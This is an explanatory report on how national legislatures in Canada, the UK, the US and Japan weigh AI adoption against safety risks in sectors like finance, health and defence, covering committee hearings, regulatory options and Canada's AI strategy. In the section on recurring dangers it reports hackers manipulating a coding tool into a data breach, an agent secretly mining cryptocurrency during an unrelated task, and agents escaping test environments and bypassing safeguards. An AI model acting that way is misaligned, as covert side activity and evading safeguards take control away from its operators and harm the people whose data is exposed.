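# How national legislatures weigh AI's economic opportunities against safety risks in strategic sectors

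## How legislatures examine AI, and which sectors they call strategic

Strategic sectors are the industries that a state treats as vital to its economy or security, such as finance, energy, health care and defence. Business groups and many ministers want national legislatures to speed up the adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) in the everyday work of firms and public bodies in these sectors, because they expect it to raise productivity. Safety researchers and rights groups want legislatures to protect the public from AI systems that fail, that criminals misuse, or that nobody can reliably control.

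Lawmakers hear roughly four positions on how to govern AI. One camp would rely on existing law and focus on adoption. Another would leave each industry's AI to the sector regulator, the public body that already supervises that industry. Others want a general AI law that covers the whole economy and imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. The last group wants binding limits on the most capable models, whatever industry uses them. The Canadian House of Commons industry committee's 2026 study of AI in strategic industries and the UK Treasury Committee's inquiry into AI in financial services both examined these positions at length.

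### What a committee can and cannot do

Legislators examine AI mostly in committees, small cross-party groups that each follow one area of government. For an inquiry, members choose a subject, take written and oral evidence, and publish a report with recommendations. This can be slow. The publications list for the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2025) starts on 3 February 2025. The committee wrote to AI providers that September, received replies in October, and exchanged letters during the autumn with the Economic Secretary to the Treasury, a junior finance minister. It reported on 20 January 2026 and published the responses on 16 April, more than fourteen months after it began.

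Other committees move faster. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described a first session on 13 October at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Members immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned officials. Five weeks later the committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which also drew on testimony from April.

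Committees have some power to compel evidence. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that it can require written evidence and documents, examine witnesses and appoint specialist advisers. Canadian committees can also order documents. Minutes in the Standing Committee on Science and Research's *SRSR Committee Meeting* record a motion to make two government departments hand over documents within seven days.

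In a Canadian committee hearing, each witness speaks for up to five minutes, and then members from each party take timed turns asking questions, with six minutes for each opening turn. These limits can cut testimony short. On 1 June 2026, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that he had no time to set out his principles for regulation, and the chair cut him off just as he reached the risks of the most advanced systems. Votes in the House had delayed the start of the hearing, according to the committee's *Evidence* (2026), the edited transcript of its hearings.

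Committees also receive written briefs. Universities Canada, an association of universities, asked for money to train AI talent and for a fund to help universities bring their AI discoveries to market in its *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2026). Analysts from the Library of Parliament support members with research at every stage of a study, as two of them told the same committee.

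Committees also examine bills, which brings them closer to making law than an inquiry does. The Canadian industry committee took evidence on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the country's attempt at a general AI law, about two years before its current study. A bill still needs the votes of the whole legislature, and this one did not pass.

The recommendations in an inquiry report are not binding, and ministers may decline them. According to a notice in the Standing Committee on Finance's (2026) budget report, such reports usually contain a synopsis of the testimony, the recommendations and the reasons for them. Canadian committees offer recommendations "for the consideration of the House of Commons or the Government". This standard wording appears in the House of Commons' *CHPC Committee Report*, in which the heritage committee urged ministers to protect artists' copyright from AI.

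A committee can usually get a government response, a formal reply in which ministers or regulators may accept or reject each recommendation. In Canada the committee requests one under Standing Order 109, a rule of the House, as the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology did in an earlier *INDU Committee Report*. In the UK the government has two months to respond, according to the web edition of the Joint Committee on Human Rights report. The Bank of England, which responds on its own behalf, dated its reply to the Treasury Committee just under two months after the committee's report, but the full set of responses came out nearly three months after the report.

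US cabinet members do not sit in Congress, and no convention obliges the administration to answer a committee report point by point. Many hearings produce no report. At a House oversight subcommittee hearing led by the Republican Nancy Mace on 17 September 2025, experts urged Congress to write a federal framework for AI, according to CADE's *US lawmakers debate promise and risks of artificial intelligence*. Such hearings matter mainly as preparation for legislation, because congressional committees draft and rewrite bills themselves and can stop a bill by not taking it up.

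### Which industries count

No committee here uses a fixed test of what makes a sector strategic. The Treasury Committee calls finance one of the UK's "most strategically important sectors". The Canadian motion that launched the industry committee's study refers to "strategic industries, particularly in construction and manufacturing". A separate motion on defence in the same minutes (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *INDU Committee Meeting*) names aerospace, cyber security, heavy industry and the bioeconomy, among others.

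Witnesses extended the "strategic" category to more industries. Brian Gallant, who heads the trade association Space Canada, told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that space "is certainly a strategic industry" because virtually all defence operations depend on it. Dugan O'Neil of Simon Fraser University made a similar case for computing infrastructure, which he ranked with energy. Both had an interest in the label, since Gallant represents more than a hundred space organisations and O'Neil's university hosts advanced computing facilities. Their reasoning is still the best guide to how lawmakers use the word. An industry counts as strategic if the economy depends heavily on it, or if other vital services stop when it does. The second criterion gives lawmakers reason both to fund AI in the industry and to worry about what happens when the AI fails.

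### The dangers that recur

The most familiar danger is harm to individuals, such as when a faulty system refuses someone a loan or misreads a patient's scan. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and about AI that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause. People often do not know that a system has assessed them, and the assessment is hard to contest because the system is opaque.

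Failure can also spread through a whole sector when many firms depend on the same model or supplier. Ewan Reid, whose company Mission Control puts AI on spacecraft, gave the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology a small example. OpenAI bought a company that provided his firm with AI training services and closed the service, leaving him with no recourse. A similar closure would concern the finance ministry if every bank in a country relied on the supplier.

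Attackers misuse AI too. At the Canadian study's first hearing, on 9 March 2026, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada said that hackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into breaching Mexican government systems and stealing data on more than 100 million people (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has described rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance and biological weapons.

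Loss of control, one of the four risks, means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. An AI agent takes actions on a computer by itself, sometimes for hours, whereas a chatbot only replies. Tessari L'Allié gave the example of an agent built at the Chinese company Alibaba, which he said had secretly started mining cryptocurrency while working on an unrelated task. He called such incidents precursors, which is a forecast, but the incidents themselves have become harder to dismiss. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that agents had broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards.

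One concern fits none of these headings. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who once led an Anthropic team testing whether the company's AI could pursue hidden agendas, told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that AI could match or outperform people in almost all important white-collar roles within roughly five to ten years. He argued that workers would then permanently lose their bargaining power, and that governments would have less reason to heed citizens whose labour they no longer needed. No sector regulator is responsible for this risk, because it could arise without any AI system malfunctioning.

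Much of the debate about misuse and loss of control concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can draft contracts, write software and analyse medical records, so its uses span many industries and no single regulator oversees them all. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and advise government on their risks. The UK's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, is not a regulator and relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily.

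### A ladder of options

The remedies that witnesses and committees propose run from light to heavy.

1. Existing law. Privacy, consumer and discrimination law bind a firm whether or not it uses AI. "Existing laws also apply to AI," the law professor Michael Geist told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 23 March 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights accepts that many laws may apply but finds the whole "patchy and confused".
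2. Guidance. A regulator explains how it reads its present rules where AI is involved, without creating new ones.
3. Regulatory sandboxes. Firms try out a product under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed for a time.
4. Sector duties. Each regulator writes binding rules for AI in its own industry. Sookman's example was Health Canada for medical AI and the federal banking supervisor for AI in banks, with some central coordination.
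5. A general AI law. The European Union has one, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants one for the UK. Such laws single out high-risk uses, those that can harm health, safety or rights, for stricter duties.
6. Limits on frontier models. The duties fall on the developer, often before any bank or hospital has touched the product. Among the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in UK law are the lack of a right of access to models for testing, of mandatory incident reporting, and of a power to halt deployment.
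7. A ban. Tessari L'Allié asked Canada for an immediate moratorium on the latest generation of AI agents.

Few people take a single position on AI regulation. Sookman told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that new AI laws slow deployment, because suppliers launch first in larger markets with easier rules and because contract talks stall over who carries the legal risk. He had opposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act because it concentrated authority in one ministry and left nearly everything to later regulations. But he would copy US state laws on protecting children online, transparency and potential catastrophes, arguing that AI companies already comply with them in their main market.

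The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the UK may need to combine targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, since each has limits on its own.

### The Canadian industry committee's study

Canada began its study after an AI bill had failed and with no agreement on what should replace it. A month before the hearings, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada's AI task force is split* that industry groups among the government's AI advisers favoured light regulation, while academics wanted legislation immediately. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested that he would not revive the old bill in full.

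Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc Québécois, an opposition party that runs candidates only in Quebec, proposed the study, and the committee adopted his motion on 22 September 2025. He was the committee's second vice-chair, a post that House rules reserve for an opposition party other than the largest. The first vice-chair was Raquel Dancho, a Conservative (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2025). Ben Carr, a Liberal, was chair when the hearings opened.

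Ste-Marie's motion, in the minutes of the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, covers a good deal of ground:

- the use of AI in strategic industries;
- personal data and Canada's exposure to foreign companies;
- openings for Canadian and Quebec AI firms;
- the federal legislation that should regulate these companies;
- copyright;
- the government's plan for the industry;
- the links between AI and quantum computing.

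He named witnesses including the minister, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI company Cohere and the AI infrastructure teams at the telecoms firms Bell and TELUS. He also set a minimum of five meetings. The text is mostly about sovereignty and industrial policy. It does not explicitly mention misuse by attackers or loss of control, although both came up in the first opening statement members heard.

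That statement came on 9 March 2026, more than five months after the motion. The committee held more than its minimum of five meetings and covered more industries over time, adding manufacturing on 13 April, telecommunications and data centres on 30 April, and space on 1 June. Defence got less attention. Autonomous weapons came up only once, in Bengio's testimony, according to Nello Giuliani, a student volunteer with Mines Action Canada, which campaigns to ban them.

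The government released a national AI strategy on 4 June, before the committee had finished its hearings. The strategy was built around jobs, sovereignty and adoption, and Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, found it thin on safety. Solomon defended it before the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2026) on 15 June. He described the government as "team pragmatic", between "team pompom", who think any regulation might hurt the economy, and "team pitchfork", who would stop building altogether. That position rules out both extremes but leaves open how much regulation the government would support.

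The last hearing took place the next day. Giuliani expected a report once the House returned in the autumn, but there is no sign of one as of early December 2026. In late July, the page of the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology listed recent reports on spending estimates and US tariffs but none on AI. The committee's recommendations therefore remain unknown, and for now its study provides only testimony.

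Canada's Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology is also studying AI and has until 31 December 2026 to deliver its final report. Legree (2026) reported on 1 December, in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*, that members of the House of Commons from several parties are interested in creating a standing committee devoted to AI.

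## The case for rapid adoption under existing law

People who want AI used widely and soon start from the harm that delay can do. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, a system called CHARTWatch tracks patients' blood pressure, heart rate and other data, and warns staff hours before someone is likely to deteriorate. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) cites a study in which unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital turned the system on. The study is a before-and-after comparison from one hospital, and the government picked it as a showcase. But if the figure is even roughly right, a law that delayed such systems for a year would lead to deaths that nobody would trace back to the law.

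Advocates extend this reasoning to the whole economy. They expect AI to raise productivity almost everywhere and countries that adopt it late to lose industries to rivals. They also hold that existing law covers most of the harms, and that legislatures that write AI statutes early will make mistakes that are hard to undo. A supporter of strict regulation could accept the claims about productivity and competition, so the disagreement is mostly over the claims about law.

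### What late adopters stand to lose

Canada's productivity has lagged for years, which makes the country a natural place to argue for rapid adoption. Brian Gallant of Space Canada told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that slow adoption of new technology was one of the causes, and that living standards depend on fixing it. The Government of Canada cites forecasts that wider use of AI will add between 0.3% and 1.1% a year to labour productivity, before counting any effect of its own strategy. After ten years, output per worker would be about 3% higher at the low end of that range and about 12% higher at the high end.

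About 8% of small and medium-sized Canadian firms have adopted AI, compared with 18% in France, 26% in Germany and between 29% and 42% in the leading Nordic countries. Ministers use these figures to argue for urgency, and the figures support that argument. They are weaker evidence against regulation, since France, Germany and most of the Nordic countries belong to the European Union, whose general AI law is the one that adoption-first advocates warn about most. Most of that law's duties had not yet taken effect in 2025, so the comparison doesn't show that the law is harmless to adoption, but it does show that something other than light regulation put those countries ahead.

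Kulbir Colin Singh Dhillon, who runs the non-profit Centre for Designing Change, told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that Canada has an "AI translation problem": its researchers develop good models, but its factories, mines and supply chains are slow to use them. He counted between 50 and 150 companies building humanoid robots in China, 20 to 25 in the United States and two in Canada. After 25 years in the car industry, he feared that Canadians would again do some of the work while the intellectual property and revenue went abroad. He also said bluntly that employers would use AI to cut staff. He argued that Canada should move quickly because the job losses would come anyway and it should at least own some of the companies that profit.

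Dugan O'Neil of Simon Fraser University told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that access to public supercomputers would let more Canadian businesses try adapting AI models to their own needs. Most are small or medium-sized, he said, and many have neither an AI team nor the hardware to do this. According to O'Neil, Canada is the only G7 country without a public machine among the world's 30 most powerful. If that continues, he said, firms that want to stay competitive will have to hand their data to foreign companies, which will build it into products and "sell it back to us". He also wanted Canadians to be the first customers of small domestic AI firms in fields like agriculture and mining. On regulation, he wanted the country to work out the rules while its use of AI kept growing.

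Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made a more combative case when he opened a hearing on 8 May 2025 by comparing AI with the early internet. He argued that Congress regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s while Europe regulated it heavily. According to his statement in the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the two economies were almost the same size in 1993, and the American one is now more than 50% larger. He added that EU firms attract only 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups.

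This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Cruz himself credited the gap to both technology and shale oil and gas, and shale is unrelated to internet regulation. Europe's shallower venture capital markets, rather than its regulation, could also explain much of the funding gap.

The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that all four urged a hands-off approach. This was a marked change for Altman, who had earlier proposed a new federal agency to license and audit powerful models (Fortune, 2025). He told senators that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week and that some scientists described themselves as two or three times more productive. The productivity estimates are users' own impressions, relayed by the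 company selling the product.

Even these executives saw some role for government. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked each of them whether the country needed standards from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Su, Intrator and Smith said yes, and Altman said they were unnecessary but could help, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Common standards can speed adoption because buyers can compare products and suppliers can build once for many customers. The companies mainly opposed having to ask permission before releasing a product.

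### Why advocates distrust early AI laws

In the Canadian study, law professor Michael Geist argued against hurried legislation and reminded members of the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that existing laws already apply to AI. He said pressure to "do something" had produced a haphazard collection of proposals. His leading example was Canada's failed AI bill. He said it largely copied the EU's approach, which even some European countries, such as France, had since slowly backed away from.

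Geist's objection to regulating chatbots through an online harms law shows how a statute can have unintended effects. The government designed its earlier online harms bill for social media. After heavy criticism, it exempted private messages and did not require companies to monitor their users proactively. A conversation with a chatbot is much more like a private message than a public post, so Geist argues that extending the law to chatbots would gut those privacy protections.

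The government still introduced a safe social media act in June that covers chatbots. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that chatbot providers would have legal duties to keep children safe and to be transparent about how they do so. How the regulator applies those duties will determine whether companies can meet them without the monitoring that worried Geist.

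Geist also thought it too early for copyright reform aimed at AI training. Courts are still hearing the main cases, and some publishers and AI companies have struck deals on their own. Yet he suggested that Canada consider an exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy works for computer analysis. That exception would also be new legislation, and it would favour developers while the courts are still deciding, which makes his argument for waiting harder to defend.

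The technology lawyer Barry Sookman has argued since 2024 that Canada should watch larger countries before legislating, and he told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that his view had not changed. He compared AI with electricity and microchips, arguing that lawmakers should regulate particular uses of such a widespread technology rather than try to cover it with a single statute. If Canada's rules are stricter than its trading partners', he expects talent, capital and products to go elsewhere, which would reduce the country's access to AI without making it safer.

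Sookman also rejected the common objection that people will only use AI once the law makes them trust it. He said organisations adopt AI despite worrying about its reliability, including in Canada, the UK and the US, which have no AI-specific legislation. But Sookman, the strongest legal witness for the adoption-first camp, thought caution was justified for increasingly autonomous frontier systems and for AI that controls critical infrastructure.

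Relying on existing law works only if that law is adequate, and nobody in Canada seems to think the country's privacy statute is. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who advises companies on AI risk, pointed out to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the statute predates the smartphone. She said clearer rules on collecting and using personal data would protect people and help developers assemble Canadian datasets that others could trust. Geist put privacy reform at the top of his list.

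Geist next proposed an AI transparency act. He cited the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's behaviour on ChatGPT eight months earlier, but the company had not reported it to the police. After the shooting, Solomon summoned its executives to Ottawa. Geist told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that it shouldn't take a ministerial meeting to find out when a company bans an account or calls the police. His act would make AI companies publish such policies and disclose which works their language models contain, so that creators could ask for removal. It would also require public reports on attempts by governments and police to target users or take down content.

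A law like this is attractive because it costs little to follow and is hard to get badly wrong. It does not require officials to sort AI systems into risk classes or approve them in advance. But it also does little. With such a law, the public would have known OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police, but the threshold would have been the same.

Canada has begun to legislate on part of this agenda. On 15 June the government tabled the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Solomon told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the bill would give people a right to have their data deleted, require openness about automated decisions on mortgages and jobs, combat the use of personal data to set prices, and create a regulator with enforcement powers. In its national strategy, the government promises "work" on transparency, including watermarks for AI-generated content, but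 not a transparency act. When Gabriel Ste-Marie asked whether a bill like the old AI legislation would follow, the minister responded by citing the strategy's targets for jobs and adoption.

Delay can also lock in mistakes, which weakens the argument against early laws. Companies build products, sign contracts and hire lobbyists around whatever rules exist. Yoshua Bengio, who appeared alongside Geist, told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that governments needed to go faster, and noted how quickly they had acted in the pandemic. Geist answers this implicitly by proposing to legislate soon where the problem is already well understood, as with privacy, and to wait elsewhere. That works if the dangers arrive slowly enough for lawmakers to understand them first.

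### Canada's AI for All strategy

Canada's national strategy, AI for All, released on 4 June 2026, is the fullest attempt here to turn the argument for adoption into a programme. It names five priority sectors: health and life sciences, energy and natural resources, transportation, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics. Finance is not among them, and defence enters mainly through technologies with both civilian and military uses.

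The strategy's central target is for 60% of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%. At the June hearing, Solomon twice gave the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology the 60% figure, but in between he said "50-plus per cent". The strategy states the 60% target twice, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) gave the same number and date at the launch. The strategy's list of expected outcomes contains no separate 50% goal, so the minister was probably speaking loosely.

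AI adoption would have to grow much faster to reach 60% by 2034. Statistics Canada found that 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and that 14.5% planned to by mid-2026. If those plans worked out, adoption rose by 2.5 percentage points in a year. It would now have to rise by almost six points a year.

How hard the target is to reach depends on what counts as adoption. The 12% covers firms that use AI to produce what they sell, whereas the Government of Canada's target covers businesses that "will have adopted AI tools". Nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized firms have already experimented with generative AI. With a loose enough survey question, the government could get most of the way to its target without much change in the economy, so a committee that wants to hold ministers to the target should first ask them which survey they will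 use.

The strategy promises to help create "up to" 250,000 jobs by 2031 in one place but projects "over" 250,000 in another, which makes the same number both a maximum and a minimum. Neither figure subtracts the jobs that AI might eliminate. The strategy also offers up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people. Half of these will come through student placements and a summer jobs programme, so many of them will be short-term. The government hopes higher productivity will raise GDP by 3%, or nearly $200 billion.

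The main spending commitments, in millions of Canadian dollars, are these.

| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Access Fund (expansion) | 700 | Affordable domestic computing for smaller firms |
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | 500 | Adoption and commercialisation across the regions |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | 500 | Capital for AI firms, sometimes in return for a public stake |
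| First "AI mission" | 200 | Better health outcomes |
| Two health data projects | 200 | Linking hospital and research data |
| National AI institutes | 130 | Turning research into companies |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | Research and model evaluations |
| Creative Technology Program | 50 | Helping artists use AI on their own terms |
| CanCode | 30 | Digital skills for schoolchildren |

These add up to about $2.4 billion, or about $2.2 billion if the health data projects are part of the health mission, which the document leaves unclear. Raquel Dancho, the Conservative vice-chair, gave a total of $2.3 billion at the hearing. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) put the total at more than $2 billion and noted that the package mixes new and previously announced measures. The table leaves out LIFT, a loan programme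 at the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada that helps smaller firms pay for AI tools. The strategy gives it $500 million. Solomon told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that $1.5 billion would flow through the bank and LIFT, but did not explain the difference.

In Statistics Canada data cited in the strategy, 78% of firms that don't use AI said they did not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. Cheap computing will do little for these firms. Practical advice and visible successes in their own industries might do more, and the health mission and the regional programme at least aim to provide them.

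None of this points to regulation as the main obstacle to adoption. The Government of Canada describes low literacy and low trust as the binding constraints. Hamza Jahangir of Oracle told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that cost, a lack of skills and complicated procurement hold smaller organisations back. Sookman's stalled contracts are evidence that regulation is an obstacle, but they come from companies that already want to buy AI. For other companies, the figures cited by advocates of rapid adoption make a better case for training and support than for leaving AI unregulated.

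### Whose servers, and whose law

The more hospitals and banks in a country like Canada rely on AI, the more they rely on foreign companies, and a foreign government could restrict or withdraw the service. Canadian advocates of adoption have therefore made domestic control of data and computing part of their case. The Government of Canada calls its method "build-partner-buy", which means building key capabilities at home where possible and otherwise working with allies or buying what is on the market.

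The plans include a public supercomputer by 2031 and partnerships, still being finalised at the time, that would supply 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030. According to the same document, commercial users in Canada will need an estimated 5.5 gigawatts by 2030, so the partnerships would cover about 15% of demand, and large foreign cloud companies are expected to supply much of the rest. Canada would gain a domestic alternative for its most sensitive work, but most of its AI would probably still run on foreign-owned machines.

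Some witnesses treated keeping data in Canada as equivalent to controlling it. At the telecommunications hearing on 30 April, one told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that Canadians' personal information must stay on Canadian soil, citing data breaches at Telus Digital, Rogers, Fido and Freedom Mobile. But those are Canadian brands, and hackers can still reach a database stored in Canada.

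Geist told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that if Canadian privacy law does not govern how companies use Canadian data, the servers "could be in Gatineau", across the river from Parliament, and it wouldn't matter. The Conservative MP Kelly DeRidder complained to him that $240 million in public money had gone indirectly to the American firm CoreWeave for a data centre when the Canadian company eStruxture could have done the job. Geist answered that Canadian ownership doesn't guarantee protection either, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from companies within their jurisdiction even when the data is stored abroad. A Canadian company with no American ties might escape the law, but he thought such a company would be too small to protect the data properly and would have acquired American ties by the time it grew large enough.

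Jahangir told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that sovereignty should rest on safeguards that customers can verify, such as strong encryption, strict access controls and auditable records. This definition suits Oracle, an American company that sells "sovereign" cloud services from Toronto and Montreal, but it has some merit. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, a provider that receives a court order can hand over only scrambled data. However, an AI model normally has to read data unscrambled to work on it. Confidential computing, which Jahangir also mentioned, tries to solve this problem by protecting data while a computer processes it.

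Geist's own remedy, a stronger privacy law, is also incomplete. Canada can punish a company for mishandling data, but it can't cancel an American court order, and a company caught between the two may decide which penalty to pay. DeRidder pressed Solomon on this point the day Solomon tabled the privacy bill. Solomon told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that a new regulator would enforce the rules and that companies sending data across the border would have to complete a privacy impact assessment. Such assessments would leave the conflict between the two countries' laws in place, even if they exposed it.

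Building data centres in Canada also needs local consent. At the same hearing, the Conservative MP Michael Guglielmin cited a poll in which 68% of Canadians opposed a large data centre near their homes, and he complained that operators had no duty to disclose their energy and water use. In September the federal government published principles for responsible data centre development, which 23 companies backed, according to The Wire Report's *Feds announce principles for data centre development* (2026).

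### Sandboxes, and a law without fines

Advocates of adoption do want some legislation, mainly to clear obstacles. Their preferred tool is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with one rule relaxed, because nobody knows in advance which old rules get in the way of AI. The trial can show whether the rule was still protecting anyone, which gives lawmakers evidence for keeping or repealing it.

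At the May 2025 hearing Cruz promised a bill of this kind, and he introduced it that September as the SANDBOX Act. A company would ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from a particular federal rule and explain the risks to the public and how it planned to limit them. The agency responsible for the rule would review the request. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total. Ten years is long for an experiment, and a waiver held for that long would in practice repeal the rule for one company while its competitors might still have to obey it.

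In the UK, a regulator can relax its own rules for a trial, but it generally cannot suspend a requirement that Parliament has written into statute. In October 2025 the government proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which firms could test products under supervision with selected requirements temporarily suspended. It is using the Regulating for Growth Bill to legislate for sandboxes. Legislators most need to examine the list of protections that no trial may relax, because members of the public who take part bear the risk if a relaxed rule turns out to have been necessary.

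Japan favors rapid adoption even though it has an AI statute. Its parliament, the Diet, passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act created an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to draw up a basic plan for AI research and use. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the act sets no fines for those that don't. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and offer guidance. Existing criminal, privacy and copyright laws still apply.

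This design avoids much of the danger that Geist described, since the government can revise a plan far more easily than a statute. But it relies on companies caring what the government thinks of them. That may hold for large Japanese firms that deal with ministries regularly, but a foreign developer with few staff or assets in Japan has less reason to care.

### The American fight over state laws

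In the United States, Congress has passed no general AI law, so the adoption camp worries mainly about state laws. A company that sells nationwide may face different AI rules in each state. Pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, would remove that burden. In his opening statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz cited as a precedent the moratorium that Congress put on certain internet taxes in 1998 to keep the states from fragmenting the online market. He said it lasted ten years, but the original law ran for three, and Congress later extended it.

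The 1998 law is a narrower precedent than his use of it suggests. It stopped states from taxing internet access and from singling out online trade for special taxes, but left their consumer protection and fraud laws in place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from the bill. Many Republicans who generally favoured light regulation were unwilling to stop their own states from protecting children or musicians.

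Within months, Republicans were again promoting language to block states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported that November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In a December executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

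An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law overrides state law when Congress has legislated or when an agency uses power that Congress gave it, and Congress has passed little legislation on AI and given agencies little power over it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase these state laws and has contested every federal attempt since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

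By June 2026 the proposal had narrowed and gained a Democratic sponsor. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a draft House bill that would override state laws for three years. The bill covers state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That would seem to leave states freer to regulate how employers or insurers use AI.

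The outcome also matters outside the United States. Sookman's advice that Canada copy some American state laws depends on AI companies having to follow those laws in the United States. If Congress overrode them without replacing them, a Canadian copy would become the kind of unique national requirement he warned against.

As of early December 2026, the state laws survive and Congress has not agreed on a national replacement. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state laws to outlast the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard. The companies may then get the single set of rules they asked for, though Democrats will probably want stricter duties on developers in exchange.

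## The case for leaving each industry's AI to its own regulator

Barry Sookman wanted lawmakers to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology as a whole. Many people who agree with him would give that job to sector regulators, because they already know what can go wrong in their industries. A medicines regulator can judge whether a diagnostic tool misses too many tumours, and a banking supervisor can judge whether a lending model would fail in a recession. A regulator responsible for AI across the economy would have to learn both industries, or judge both products on general qualities such as transparency, which might matter far more in one than in the other.

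Supporters also argue that sector rules last longer when they specify results rather than technology. A rule against selling people unsuitable investments applies to a salesman, a website or a chatbot, so it does not need redrafting when the technology changes. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told a hearing on 15 October 2025 that a regulator that had written AI rules early might have kept AI out of credit decisions as too risky (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). She said the FCA had since seen many cases in which customers did better with it. She seemed to have the EU in mind, whose AI law classes credit scoring as high-risk. That classification adds duties but does not ban the practice, so her example is a better argument against bans than against the EU's approach.

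The remaining argument is that a separate AI regulator would duplicate existing supervision. A bank already has staff who deal with its supervisor, which can demand documents and impose fines. An AI regulator would ask about the same lending model and might reach a different conclusion. But large British banks already have more than one supervisor. The FCA polices how they treat customers, while the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that they are financially sound. Leaving AI to these bodies avoids adding another regulator but doesn't remove the existing overlap.

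In December 2024, a bipartisan task force of 24 US House members favoured relying on the agencies that already oversee each industry, with Congress legislating step by step where those agencies fell short. Jay Obernolte, who chaired the task force, later co-wrote a draft bill to override state laws on AI development.

British finance is a favourable place to test leaving AI to sector regulators, because its regulators have wide powers and decades of experience with mathematical models. The academic Neil Lawrence pointed out in evidence in June 2025 that finance also has accounting, a long-established system for managing data quality that many other fields lack (transcript published by UK Parliament). If the approach causes trouble in finance, it will probably cause more in industries with weaker regulators.

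### Two regimes that predate the AI boom

The FCA's claim that it needs no AI rulebook depends mainly on two sets of rules. The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm has to decide whom a product is for, charge a fair price, explain the product clearly and support customers who run into trouble. It also has to collect evidence that customers are getting the results it intended. The duty could encourage firms to tell customers about their use of AI, according to the law firm Linklaters in *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*.

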